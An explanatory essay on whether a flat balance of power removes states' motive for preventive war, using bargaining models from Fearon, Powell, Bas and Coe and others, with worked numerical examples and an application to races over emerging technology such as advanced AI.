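# Whether a plateau in rival power removes the case for preventive war over emerging technology

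## What the question asks

A preventive war is one that a state starts when its rival is not about to attack, to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, summarizes the logic as "better now than later". Leaders see an adversary rising and expect their own relative power to decline. They fear that this will mean less leverage in negotiations, growing demands from the other side, and perhaps a war on worse terms. In Levy's account, the main issue is power, and the particular disputes between the two states are secondary.

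If Levy is right about the motive, a rival that has stopped gaining gives no reason for preventive war. A war in five years would carry the same odds as a war today, so a state loses nothing militarily by waiting. It may even gain, because the rival's government may change or the dispute may ease. If matters do not improve, the state can still fight later. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), a study for the American research organisation RAND, makes this point about enemy attacks that are still far off. In the simplest formal models of bargaining between states, a constant balance of power also creates no preventive motive.

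Tufts Now (2026) interviewed Michael Beckley, a political scientist who argues that the emergence of rising powers has stalled and that debt, slow growth and ageing populations weigh on most large states. Beckley hopes that a world without surging powers will be less contentious, but fears that some slowing states will strike while they still can. Which outcome is more likely depends on what exactly has stalled and on what people mean by a case for war.

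### Preventive war, preemptive attack and preventive strike

Germany in 1914 is the usual example of preventive thinking. Its leaders believed that rapid industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to defeat and that a major European war was coming anyway, so they thought it better to fight in 1914 than later. Like most wars, this one also had other causes, which is why Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive for war and is wary of treating preventive war as a type of war. A plateau in a rival's power could remove the preventive motive and leave the other causes in place.

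A preemptive attack is one that a state begins because it believes its rival is about to strike. In 1967 Israel attacked Egypt, believing that an Arab assault was close. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues consider the resulting Six-Day War arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. They distinguish the preemptor, who wants to strike first rather than second, from the preventer, who wants to fight sooner rather than later. Preemption therefore has little to do with the trend in power, since a state could find its rival preparing to attack even after the two had been equally powerful for thirty years.

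A preventive strike is a limited attack that aims to destroy or delay a rival's capability without defeating the rival. Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is the standard example. The attacker has to ask narrower questions than a state planning a war. Levy lists several, including how the target will respond, whether the strike will degrade the capability, and how soon the target could rebuild. A strike may not be worth the risk if the programme can recover within a few years, and retaliation could turn it into a war.

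The answer depends partly on the definition of preventive war. Levy defines it as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Under that definition, a state that expects no shift cannot fight a preventive war, so the claim about plateaus is true by definition. Levy acknowledges that other scholars define the term differently. One includes action against any grave threat to national security, including a loss of status, and another includes action to prevent a breakdown of international order. Neither threat need involve a change in the military balance. A state may also attack another out of opportunism, because the other is vulnerable and not because of fear of what it may do later. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues exclude such attacks from their subject. A flat military balance could therefore end preventive war in Levy's sense and still leave the same two states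 with reasons to fight.

### Relative power and absolute capability

Relative power is a state's ability to win a war against a particular rival. Formal models represent it as a probability of victory, *p*. It differs from absolute capability, which is the amount a state has, such as its number of missiles. Suppose that state A has 100 missiles, state B has 50, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the missiles. A's chance is then 100/150, or two in three. If an arms race doubles both arsenals, A's chance is 200/300, which is still two in three.

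That rule is a simplification. If victory depended on the difference in numbers, A would have gained, because its lead grew from 50 missiles to 100. The build-up also lets each side do more damage, so a war could be more destructive even if the odds of winning stayed the same. Allies matter too, because the balance between two states can hold steady while the balance between their coalitions shifts. Levy writes that German military leaders in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together.

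A power shift is a change in relative power that varies in size and speed. Even a limited shift can reduce the stronger state's bargaining leverage, whether or not the rival overtakes it. Levy expects the motive for war to be stronger when the anticipated shift is larger and when leaders expect it to be permanent. A fast shift may add to the pressure because it leaves less time to find allies or rearm. Power shifts are dangerous because they create a commitment problem. The rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but it cannot bind itself to that promise, and the declining state knows this.

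### Three meanings of "plateau"

A plateau is a period in which relative power between two rivals stays roughly flat. The word describes a stretch of time and leaves open what follows it. People use it for at least three different situations:

- Aggregate power has gone flat. The two economies and armed forces keep the same proportion to each other.
- The gap in one technology has gone flat. One side trails in, say, missiles or computer chips, and neither catches up nor falls further behind.
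- The future balance is expected to stay flat. Leaders look ahead and see no shift coming.

The argument against preventive war depends on expecting the rival's power to stay level. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) ties the strength of the preventive motive to how fast a state expects to decline militarily, how far behind it expects to fall and how likely it thinks a future war is. These are all forecasts, and a past plateau is only evidence about the future, which can be poor evidence.

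The Lowy Institute (2024), an Australian think tank that ranks the power of 27 countries and territories in the Indo-Pacific, found that China's overall power was "plateauing" below that of the United States. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that, in the same index, China had closed more than a quarter of the lead in military capability that the United States held in 2018. China's overall power was therefore levelling off while the balance in military capability, the component that matters most in a war, kept shifting. Patton (2025), in *Turbulence and uncertainty*, reported that the gap in overall power also shrank, by more than two points, in the following year's index.

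A hypothetical pair of rivals shows how much the meanings can differ. State A is a year ahead of state B in developing a new weapon, which has no military value until it works.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 (today) | Year 7 (forecast) | Year 8 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's share of the pair's combined output and forces | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| B's lag in the new technology | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
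| States with a working weapon | none | none | none | A only | A and B |
| B's chance of winning a war (*p*) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

An analyst in year 5 would correctly report that both aggregate power and the technology gap had plateaued. Yet B's leaders expect their chance of victory to fall by two thirds within two years, because a steady gap means that A will get the technology first. If B were a year ahead instead, the same flat record would alarm A. In the forecast for year 8, B's odds return to their old level only if A has not used its year alone with the technology to disarm B or dictate terms, so the strength of B's motive depends on how much A could do in twelve months. A sudden jump in a rival's capability after a flat period is called a breakout, and a first nuclear weapon is the clearest case.

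A peaking power is a state whose long rise is slowing or ending and which may expect decline. Its established rival sees a challenger that has levelled off, but its own leaders may see the strongest position they will ever hold. Beckley, in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, describes such states as the most dangerous kind of the past 150 years, because a long boom gave them the means to expand and the slowdown then gave them the motive. If Beckley is right, a plateau in the challenger's power removes the established power's motive for war but may give the challenger one.

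### Three meanings of "the case for war"

A case for war can mean what moves leaders to fight, what would serve the state's interest, or what would be justified. A plateau affects each differently.

Leaders' motive for preventive war depends on what they believe about a rival's power. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues point out that Germany's leaders in 1914 overestimated how fast Russia was growing, and that the error did not weaken their wish for an early war. Likewise, a plateau in a rival's power has no effect on leaders' motive if they do not believe in it, however well the statistics support it. Leaders who wrongly believe in a plateau may take no action while the rival gains.

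Whether war serves the state's interest is a separate question, because a state can be in real decline and still do worse by fighting. Levy quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Mueller, Castillo and colleagues base the calculation on how certain it is that the rival will attack if left alone, and how much better the state would fare by attacking now than by waiting for that attack. A lasting plateau shrinks the part of that advantage that comes from timing, but does not change how certain the rival's attack is. War also does harm that no measure of the balance of power includes, such as the loss of allies and the weakening of norms that protect the attacker too. A declining state has other remedies, such as new alliances, rearmament and economic recovery. Peace can also last without a plateau. Britain did not fight the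 United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

Whether a preventive war is justified is a question of law and ethics. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, the political scientist Silverstone contrasts preemption, which can count as self-defence, with preventive war, which is "simply about fear of the future". Mueller, Castillo and colleagues find that international law broadly follows that division. It accepts a truly preemptive attack and usually rejects a preventive one, since the traditional test is whether an enemy attack is imminent. A plateau changes little under that test, because an expected decline did not justify war to begin with. Those who would relax the test, for instance to allow a strike when the last chance to stop a threat is about to pass, give more weight to expected shifts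 in power.

### Why emerging technology makes the question hard

Levy thinks that counts of soldiers, ships and factories capture gradual shifts in power well but sudden ones poorly. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the completion of the trans-Siberian railway would let Russia project far more force into East Asia. A Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear programme raised comparable fears in other states. According to Levy, the indicators of the Correlates of War project, a standard dataset on national capabilities, do not adequately capture any of these three developments. A plateau in such an index is therefore weak evidence that no sudden shift is coming.

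A general staff could work out how many divisions a railway would carry, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for a technology that no army has yet used. The present example is artificial intelligence (AI). The debate centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Some strategists expect either to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all rivals. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a proposal under which states would sabotage or even physically attack a rival's AI projects before the rival gains such a lead.

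How abrupt the step would be depends partly on how AGI is defined. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines it by performance on a broad spectrum of tasks, which is compatible with slow and uneven arrival. The political scientist Karl Mueller adds a capacity for autonomous self-improvement, the feature that leads enthusiasts to predict explosive growth. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection whose contributors disagree about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps sees it in a long ambiguous period before AGI, when rivals cannot gauge each other's progress. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, and expects time lags between an idea and its use in the field. Mueller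 likewise assumes that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb the technology, which would make the step more gradual. But he argues that the risk of war depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what decision-makers believe about it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but it gives reasons to doubt that this would happen again. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a war against a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. Clear evidence that the rival's leading systems were rapidly improving themselves could change their minds, regardless of the earlier balance of power.

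## Bargaining models in which a flat balance removes the motive

Levy's phrase "better now than later" explains why a declining state might prefer a war today to one in ten years, but not why the two states would fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to agree beforehand on the division that the fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle in explaining war between rational governments. The models based on that article give the claim about plateaus its best support, but only under assumptions that real rivals may not meet.

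### Why some settlement always beats war

In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player. Both do better than war under any split that leaves each with more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

Let the disputed stake be worth 1, let state A win a war against state B with probability p, and let the war cost the two sides cA and cB in the same units. A can expect p − cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. This range moves with p, but its width is always cA + cB. If p is 0.8 and each cost is 0.1, the range is 0.7 to 0.9. If p falls to 0.3, the range moves down to 0.2 to 0.4.

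A change in the balance of power does not explain war by itself, and Fearon criticizes older writing on preventive war for treating it as if it did. The rising state has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it could offer concessions now and more later. A theory of preventive war has to explain why such an offer would fail, and Fearon explains it by the commitment problem.

### The condition for war in two rounds

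Slantchev (2005), in the lecture notes *Causes of War*, uses a two-round version that can be solved by hand. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in each round. The declining state, A, has a probability of victory of pH (high) in the first round and pL (low) in the second. The winner of a first-round war takes the whole stake in both rounds, and each side bears its cost of war only once.

The calculation starts from the second round. B could then fight and expect 1 − pL − cB, so it will not accept less than that. The most that A can get is the remainder, pL + cB. In the first round B can give A the entire stake, which is worth 1. The best that peace can offer A over both rounds is therefore:

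1 + pL + cB

If A attacks in the first round, it has a probability pH of winning a stake worth 2, and it pays its cost:

2pH − cA

A attacks if war is worth more than the best possible peace. Rearranging the terms gives the condition:

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

The term 2pH is what A can expect to seize while it is strong, and it counts double because victory now also decides the later round. A subtracts pL because, if it waits, it keeps that much strength and the bargaining leverage that comes with it. A also subtracts the two costs of war because peace avoids them. The 1 on the right is the whole of the current stake, which is the most that B can concede in advance.

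Suppose pH is 0.8 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Attacking is then worth 1.5 to A, and only pL still needs a value.

| A's later chance of winning (pL) | Best peace for A | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (plateau) | 1.90 | 0.60 | no war |
| 0.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 | no war |
| 0.45 | 1.55 | 0.95 | no war |
| 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.00 | A is indifferent |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.10 | war |

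A attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 0.4. It would not attack to prevent a drop from 0.8 to 0.45, even though that drop would make it a slight underdog.

The last row shows why B's promises fail. B expects only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war in the first round, so it would be willing to give A the whole stake now and promise A 0.6 of the stake in the next round. A would get 1.6, more than the 1.5 it expects from war, and B would get 0.4, more than 0.3. But in the second round B can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and the promise leaves it only 0.4, so it will demand more. A expects this and attacks in the first round, while it is strong.

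On a plateau, the states can reach the same totals, 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, without relying on a promise, by splitting the stake 0.8 to 0.2 in each round. Neither side can gain by breaking the arrangement in the second round, because fighting would give A only 0.7 and B only 0.1.

The result does not depend on these numbers. If pH and pL are equal, the condition becomes p − (cA + cB) > 1, which cannot hold because a probability cannot exceed 1 and both costs are positive. The result also does not depend on who bargains better. The condition assumes that A gets the best possible terms in the second round. If B gets them instead, A expects only pL − cA in that round and attacks whenever 2pH − pL > 1. With pH at 0.8, the threshold for pL rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the decline to 0.45, which did not cause war in the table, now does. A flat balance still does not cause war, because the condition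 would again require a probability above 1.

In Fearon's own model, which has no final round, the declining state tolerates almost no decline. It attacks if δq2 − q1 > c(1 − δ)², where q1 and q2 are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. If δ is 0.9 and a war costs the declining state as much as the entire stake is worth for one round, an increase in the rival's chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.24 is enough for war. Powell explains the reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where he discusses a related model of Fearon's. For a patient state, a one-time cost is trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits. If q2 equals q1, however, the left side of Fearon's condition cannot be positive, so the declining state does not attack.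 The models therefore agree that a plateau gives no motive for war, although they differ on how much decline a state will tolerate.

### Fear of a worse peace

In the second round of these games, B has become strong enough to demand more, A concedes, and the peace continues. A's reason for attacking earlier is that this later peace will be worse for it than the present one. Fearon points out that this differs from the usual account, found in the RAND study *Striking First* among others, in which a declining state strikes because it expects its rival to attack eventually.

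Fearon's examples come from 1990 and 1914. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. In his reading, the war for Kuwait was meant to stop one state from controlling enough oil to pressure the American economy. Similarly, a stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian empire from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

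A government considering preventive war fears what it will have to concede later without a fight, so its motive can be just as strong even if the rival will never attack. Evidence of the rival's good intentions does not help much either. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's aims perfectly and both want to avoid the costs of war, but the rising state still asks for more later because it can get more. Evidence that the rival will grow no stronger does answer the fear, since the rival will then have no more leverage in ten years than it has now.

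Fearon notes that a rising state that cannot make a believable promise can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, if it can do so reliably. Such a state deliberately creates a plateau. He interprets the European practice of "compensation" in this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models another method, in which a rising power keeps a wasteful trade barrier because the barrier reduces what the winner of a trade war would gain. Power still shifts in this model, but the declining side has less to gain by fighting.

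### The size and speed of the shift

Powell's 2006 article gives a general form of the argument. At any moment, each state can secure a certain amount by fighting. Because war is wasteful, the two amounts add up to less than the total to be divided. Powell calls the difference the bargaining surplus. War becomes unavoidable if the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus from one round to the next, after discounting the later amount.

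In the simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of all present and future benefits, and the rising state's probability of victory increases once, by Δ. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

The shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. With no shift, the condition becomes 0 > d, which is false for any war that does damage.

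Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, deals with the plateau more generally. He considers states that face the same situation in every round, and proves that his condition for unavoidable conflict can never hold there. Neither side's position is about to improve, so neither will have a new reason to abandon a bargain that satisfies both today. If the states value the future enough, a peaceful course is always open to them, though the proof doesn't show that they will take it. Repeated games of this kind can also have wasteful outcomes, in which each side's behaviour is a reasonable response to the other's even though both would be better off in a peaceful one. Powell considers these a weak explanation of conflict, because the theory doesn't explain why the states would end up there.

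The speed of a power shift matters because a rising state can compensate its rival only with what is available at the time. According to Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the most the rising state can credibly offer is everything being bargained over in the current round, plus whatever the declining state could still secure by fighting in the next. A sudden shift leaves the declining state almost nothing to secure in the next round, whereas a gradual one leaves it more and gives the rising state several rounds in which to make concessions.

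The table uses a worked example in Powell's framework to compare a single fall in A's chance of winning, from 0.8 to 0.3, with the same fall in five equal steps. War destroys a tenth of the benefits, each state values the next round at 80% of the current one, and A makes the offers. The stake is worth 1 in every round, which adds up to 5 after discounting. An immediate attack is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6 to A.

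| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning, single fall | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A's share in peace, single fall | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| A's chance of winning, five steps | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A's share in peace, five steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

If A's strength falls in a single step, peace is worth 2.48 to A, so A attacks in the first round. If the fall is spread over five steps, peace is worth about 3.85 and A does not attack. A starts and finishes with the same strength in both cases, but in the gradual case it can keep the whole stake for three rounds, because B would rather wait for better odds than fight at poor ones.

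Spreading a shift in power over several steps does not always prevent war. If the states value the next round at 90% of the current one, the same five steps make peace worth about 6.3 to A and an immediate attack worth 7.2, so A attacks even though no single step exceeds the bargaining surplus. Krainin (2015) finds more generally that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war. A slowdown in a rival's rise is therefore a weaker guarantee of peace than a true plateau, and how much weaker depends on how far ahead the declining state looks.

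How often real shifts are large enough is uncertain. In his 2004 article, Powell repeats an earlier judgement that shifts caused by different rates of economic growth are too small to produce war in this way, but admits that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to identify. In the later chapter, he concedes that a shift bigger than the entire bargaining surplus may seem implausible, partly because a state that suffers a shock to its resources can move spending from consumption to arms and recover some of its lost power. The strongest statistical support he reports comes from American state legislatures, where a few seats can transfer control from one party to the other. Parties that expect to lose control are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse. This finding is good evidence for the mechanism, though it provides little information about wars.

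If ordinary growth is too slow to matter, an abrupt technological lead is a more plausible source of a large shift in power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites Powell's 2006 article to support the worry that rivals might attack to stop the United States from acquiring powerful AI.

### Assumptions behind the result

Slantchev lists four reasons why fully rational states might fight: one side has information that the other lacks, a promise will not hold over time, the stake is indivisible, or peace itself is costly. A flat balance solves only the problem of promises. A plateau therefore brings peace in these models only if the other three problems are absent.

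Both sides must know that the balance will stay flat, and they must agree on what it is. If each player in Fearon's $100 example is certain of victory, war seems worth $80 to each, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. This can happen even between states whose real strengths have not changed for decades. Fearon cites the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example of such disagreement, though the trans-Siberian railway also played a part. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the quality of its own reformed army. It could not persuade the Russians by announcing its strength, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have removed its advantage.

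Doubt about the future can have a similar effect. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* observes that Iran calls its nuclear programme peaceful, but would say the same if it were seeking a weapon. A rival that has not gained power for years may likewise be unable to prove that it is not preparing a breakout.

The states must also be able to divide the stake. Suppose they are disputing a throne or a holy site that only one of them can have, and each has an even chance of winning a war that costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each and giving way is worth nothing, so both would rather fight even if the balance never moves. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. He also notes that they could draw lots. Powell adds that a fair lottery is worth 0.5 to each side, more than war,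 but the loser of the draw would then do better to fight than to accept the result. He concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem too, and one that can arise without any change in military strength.

A flat balance removes the motive only if settling the dispute does not itself change the balance. Territory is the obvious difficulty, since a mountain pass or an island may help its holder win the next war. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the new position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. In such a dispute, the balance may stay flat only until one side concedes something. Powell finds that a concession leads to war in this way only if it causes a sudden jump in military advantage. Small concessions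 that change the odds only slightly leave room for a series of peaceful adjustments.

A flat balance removes the motive for war only if striking first brings no large advantage. Suppose two states are evenly matched, a war costs each of them 0.1 of the stake's value, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. A will refrain from attacking only if its peacetime share is at least 0.55. B needs the same, and the two shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the stake can keep both from attacking, even if the balance stays level forever. Fearon's general condition for this outcome is that the difference between A's chance of winning when it attacks and when it defends exceeds the two states' combined costs of war. Here the difference is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. Powell connects this case with shifting power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance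 to strike first, so its prospects worsen between one move and the next. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to cause war alone. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage narrows the range of acceptable bargains and makes other causes of war harder to manage.

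Finally, the two-round calculation leaves out the cost of armaments. If deterring a rival is expensive enough, a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence year after year, even if the balance never changes.

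## Models in which reasons for war survive a flat balance

A plateau removes the motive for war only if both states know the balance will stay flat. Governments seldom know this about a technology still in development. A rival that has gained nothing for ten years may still make a sudden jump in the eleventh.

### The chance of a breakout

To model a possible breakout, we can keep the two-round game and make only A's later decline uncertain. As before, A wins a war today with probability 0.8, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and attacking at once is worth 1.5 to A. With probability q, B achieves a breakout between the rounds and A's chance of winning falls to 0.3. Otherwise it stays at 0.8.

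If A waits, it can get the whole stake in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round it can get its chance of winning plus B's cost of war. That comes to 0.4 after a breakout and 0.9 without one, so waiting is worth:

1 + 0.4q + 0.9(1 − q) = 1.9 − 0.5q

A attacks if this is less than 1.5, which requires q to be greater than 0.8. With only one later round at stake, A should leave B alone unless a breakout is very likely.

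Now suppose that four rounds follow the first, and that the outcome of a breakout governs all four. A war today decides five rounds, so attacking is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 = 3.9. Over the four later rounds A can get 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 = 1.3 after a breakout and 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 = 3.3 without one. Waiting is worth:

1 + 1.3q + 3.3(1 − q) = 4.3 − 2q

A now attacks if q is greater than 0.2. With n later rounds, the condition for war is:

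n × q × (pH − pL) > (1 − pH) + cA + cB

The left side is what A expects to lose in later rounds if it waits. The right side is what A gives up by attacking, which is the two costs of war and the difference between having the whole current stake for certain and having a good chance of winning it.

| Later rounds affected by a breakout | Probability of breakout above which A attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
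| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real rivals. They are calculated for the case where B concedes the entire stake in the first round to buy A off. If B conceded only the usual 0.8, every threshold in the table would be half as high.

The table seems to imply that a tiny risk of breakout justifies war if the future is long enough. That follows from treating war as a single payment of 0.1, however long the benefits last. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all present and future benefits, and both states value the future almost as much as the present, A attacks when:

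q × Δ × (1 − d) > d

This is Powell's condition for a single certain shift, except that the size of the shift, Δ, is multiplied by its probability. For a shift of 50 percentage points, A attacks only if the breakout is more than 22% likely when war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, and more than 50% likely when it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy a third, A never attacks, even if the breakout is certain. The case for acting on a small chance of breakout therefore depends on war doing little lasting damage.

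The closest published model is by Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*. One state already has a new military technology, and in every round its rival has some probability, λ, of acquiring it. The balance is flat until that happens. Each side's cost of war continues in every later round, so the state with the technology never attacks unless the shift it fears is larger than the two costs combined. A large enough shift still does not guarantee war, because the rival's success may be too unlikely in the near future. If the shift is from 0.8 to 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.1 per round, their condition reduces to:

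λ × δ / (1 − δ) > 1

δ is again the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. When δ is 0.8, A attacks if λ is above 25%. The threshold falls to 11% when δ is 0.9 and to about 5% when δ is 0.95.

In earlier models, the shift in power was certain, so a state that attacked was always preventing a shift that would have happened. In Bas and Coe's model, a state may attack a rival that would never have acquired the technology, or leave alone a rival that is about to acquire it. A plateau that would have lasted for decades can therefore end in a preventive war.

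### A race that neither side has won

The same model covers rivals that both lack the technology. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, a state that alone had the technology would win a war with probability 0.9, and the odds would be even again once both had it. In each round, A has a 5% chance of getting the technology and B has a 15% chance. Once one side has it, the other has a 15% chance per round of copying it. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per round, and δ is 0.95.

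A's odds improve by 0.4 if only A succeeds, which has a probability of 0.0425. They worsen by 0.4 if only B succeeds, which has a probability of 0.1425. The expected change is a loss of 0.04 per round. Bas and Coe's condition for war, applied to A, is:

p − cA + (expected loss) × δ / (1 − δ) > 1 + δS

S is how much more A can expect from later peace than from fighting at that point. With these numbers, the left side is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.04 × 19 = 1.16 and the right side is about 1.03, so A attacks even though nobody has the weapon and the odds have always been even. If A and B had the same chance of success, the expected loss would be zero and the left side would fall to 0.4, so A would not attack.

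The right side is small because A would gain little later from peace. Whichever state gets the technology first will attack the other to keep its monopoly, so A faces a war in either case. Scholars such as Levy had long argued that fear of a future war strengthens the preventive motive. This fear cannot arise in Fearon's model, because all the shifts in it favour the same state, which has every reason to keep the peace. The fear becomes reasonable once either side may gain. Bas and Coe apply the argument to the Six-Day War of 1967, fought before any of the belligerents had a deliverable nuclear weapon. They think that Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the war, though they acknowledge that this reading is controversial.

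### The value of waiting

In the breakout calculation, A must either attack today or accept whatever happens. In practice A could also wait and watch, and on a flat balance it loses nothing by waiting unless the breakout takes it by surprise.

Let s be the probability that, if a breakout begins, A sees it in time and can still attack at the old odds. In the version with four later rounds, such an attack is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 3.1 to A, compared with the 1.3 it gets if it misses its chance. Waiting is now worth 4.3 − 2q + 1.8qs, and A attacks today only if:

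q > 0.2 / (1 − 0.9s)

| Chance of a timely and effective strike later (s) | Probability of breakout above which A attacks today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.9 | A never attacks today |

If s is more than about 0.89, A does better by waiting, even when it knows a breakout is coming. It enjoys the current round in peace and fights in the next one.

A later strike works only if A detects the breakout and the target is still vulnerable. If A would detect 95% of breakouts but could then reach the target only half the time, s is 0.475 and the threshold drops to 35%. Good intelligence is of little use against a programme that is too deeply buried or too widely dispersed to destroy. Suppose the probability of a breakout stays at 30%. A will wait when s is 0.5, but if B gradually moves its programme underground, A will attack once s falls below about 0.37. A attacks because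 it is losing the option of attacking later, even though neither the balance of power nor the likelihood of a breakout has changed.

Bas and Coe reach a similar conclusion by letting the rival's chance of developing the weapon rise over time. At first the state that already has the weapon puts off war and its losses because the danger is remote. Its reasons for attacking grow stronger as the rival makes progress, and it may attack when the rival seems close to success. But the rival may get lucky and finish before then. An outside observer might conclude that the first state had decided to tolerate the rival's weapon, when it had actually waited too long to attack.

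The rival has a reason to hide its progress, because if A could see every step, it would attack just before the last one. When A can't see any of the steps, it has to estimate the rival's chance of success from its own experience and what it knows of the rival's abilities. For a difficult technology with many possible delays, that chance may never look high enough in any one period to justify war. Secrecy can therefore keep the peace for a while, though it also makes surprise more likely. A will ignore the rival's claims of slow progress unless it can check them. Thorough inspections could show that the rival is far from success, but a rival close to success would not want to admit inspectors.

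*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that sees a rival's efforts and progress only imperfectly. Without an agreement, the observer waits until a nuclear weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Whether war occurs depends heavily on chance, including when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. An earlier version, co-written with Bas, appears in Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012). In that version, repeated crises and wars based on mistaken estimates can occur even if the cost of war and the military value of the weapon stay the same. Buying a rival off early can also be difficult in the model, because a state may refuse a deal while its programme is young if it expects a better offer after making progress. Some programmes therefore exist partly to improve the terms for giving them up.

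### Hidden decisions to arm

The analysis so far has treated the breakout as an event with a given probability. But a government decides whether to start a weapons programme, and it considers how its rivals might respond. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro focus on that decision in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If the rival can observe the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the programme and there is peace. If the rival might miss it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

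A five-round game with illustrative numbers shows the logic. In each peaceful round, states A and B divide the stake in proportion to their chances of winning a war, which start at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Before the first round, B may secretly begin to arm, which reduces its payoff by 1. If B does so and A does not attack at once, A's chance of winning falls to 0.3 from the second round on.

| | A holds off | A attacks |
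|---|---|---|
| B does not arm | A gets 4.0, B gets 1.0 | A gets 3.9, B gets 0.9 |
| B arms | A gets 2.0, B gets 2.0 | A gets 3.9, B gets −0.1 |

If A can see what B does, it attacks if B arms and otherwise leaves B alone. B therefore does not arm, and the balance stays flat. In this case, A's readiness to go to war causes the plateau. If A gave up that option because the balance had been stable for so long, B would start to arm.

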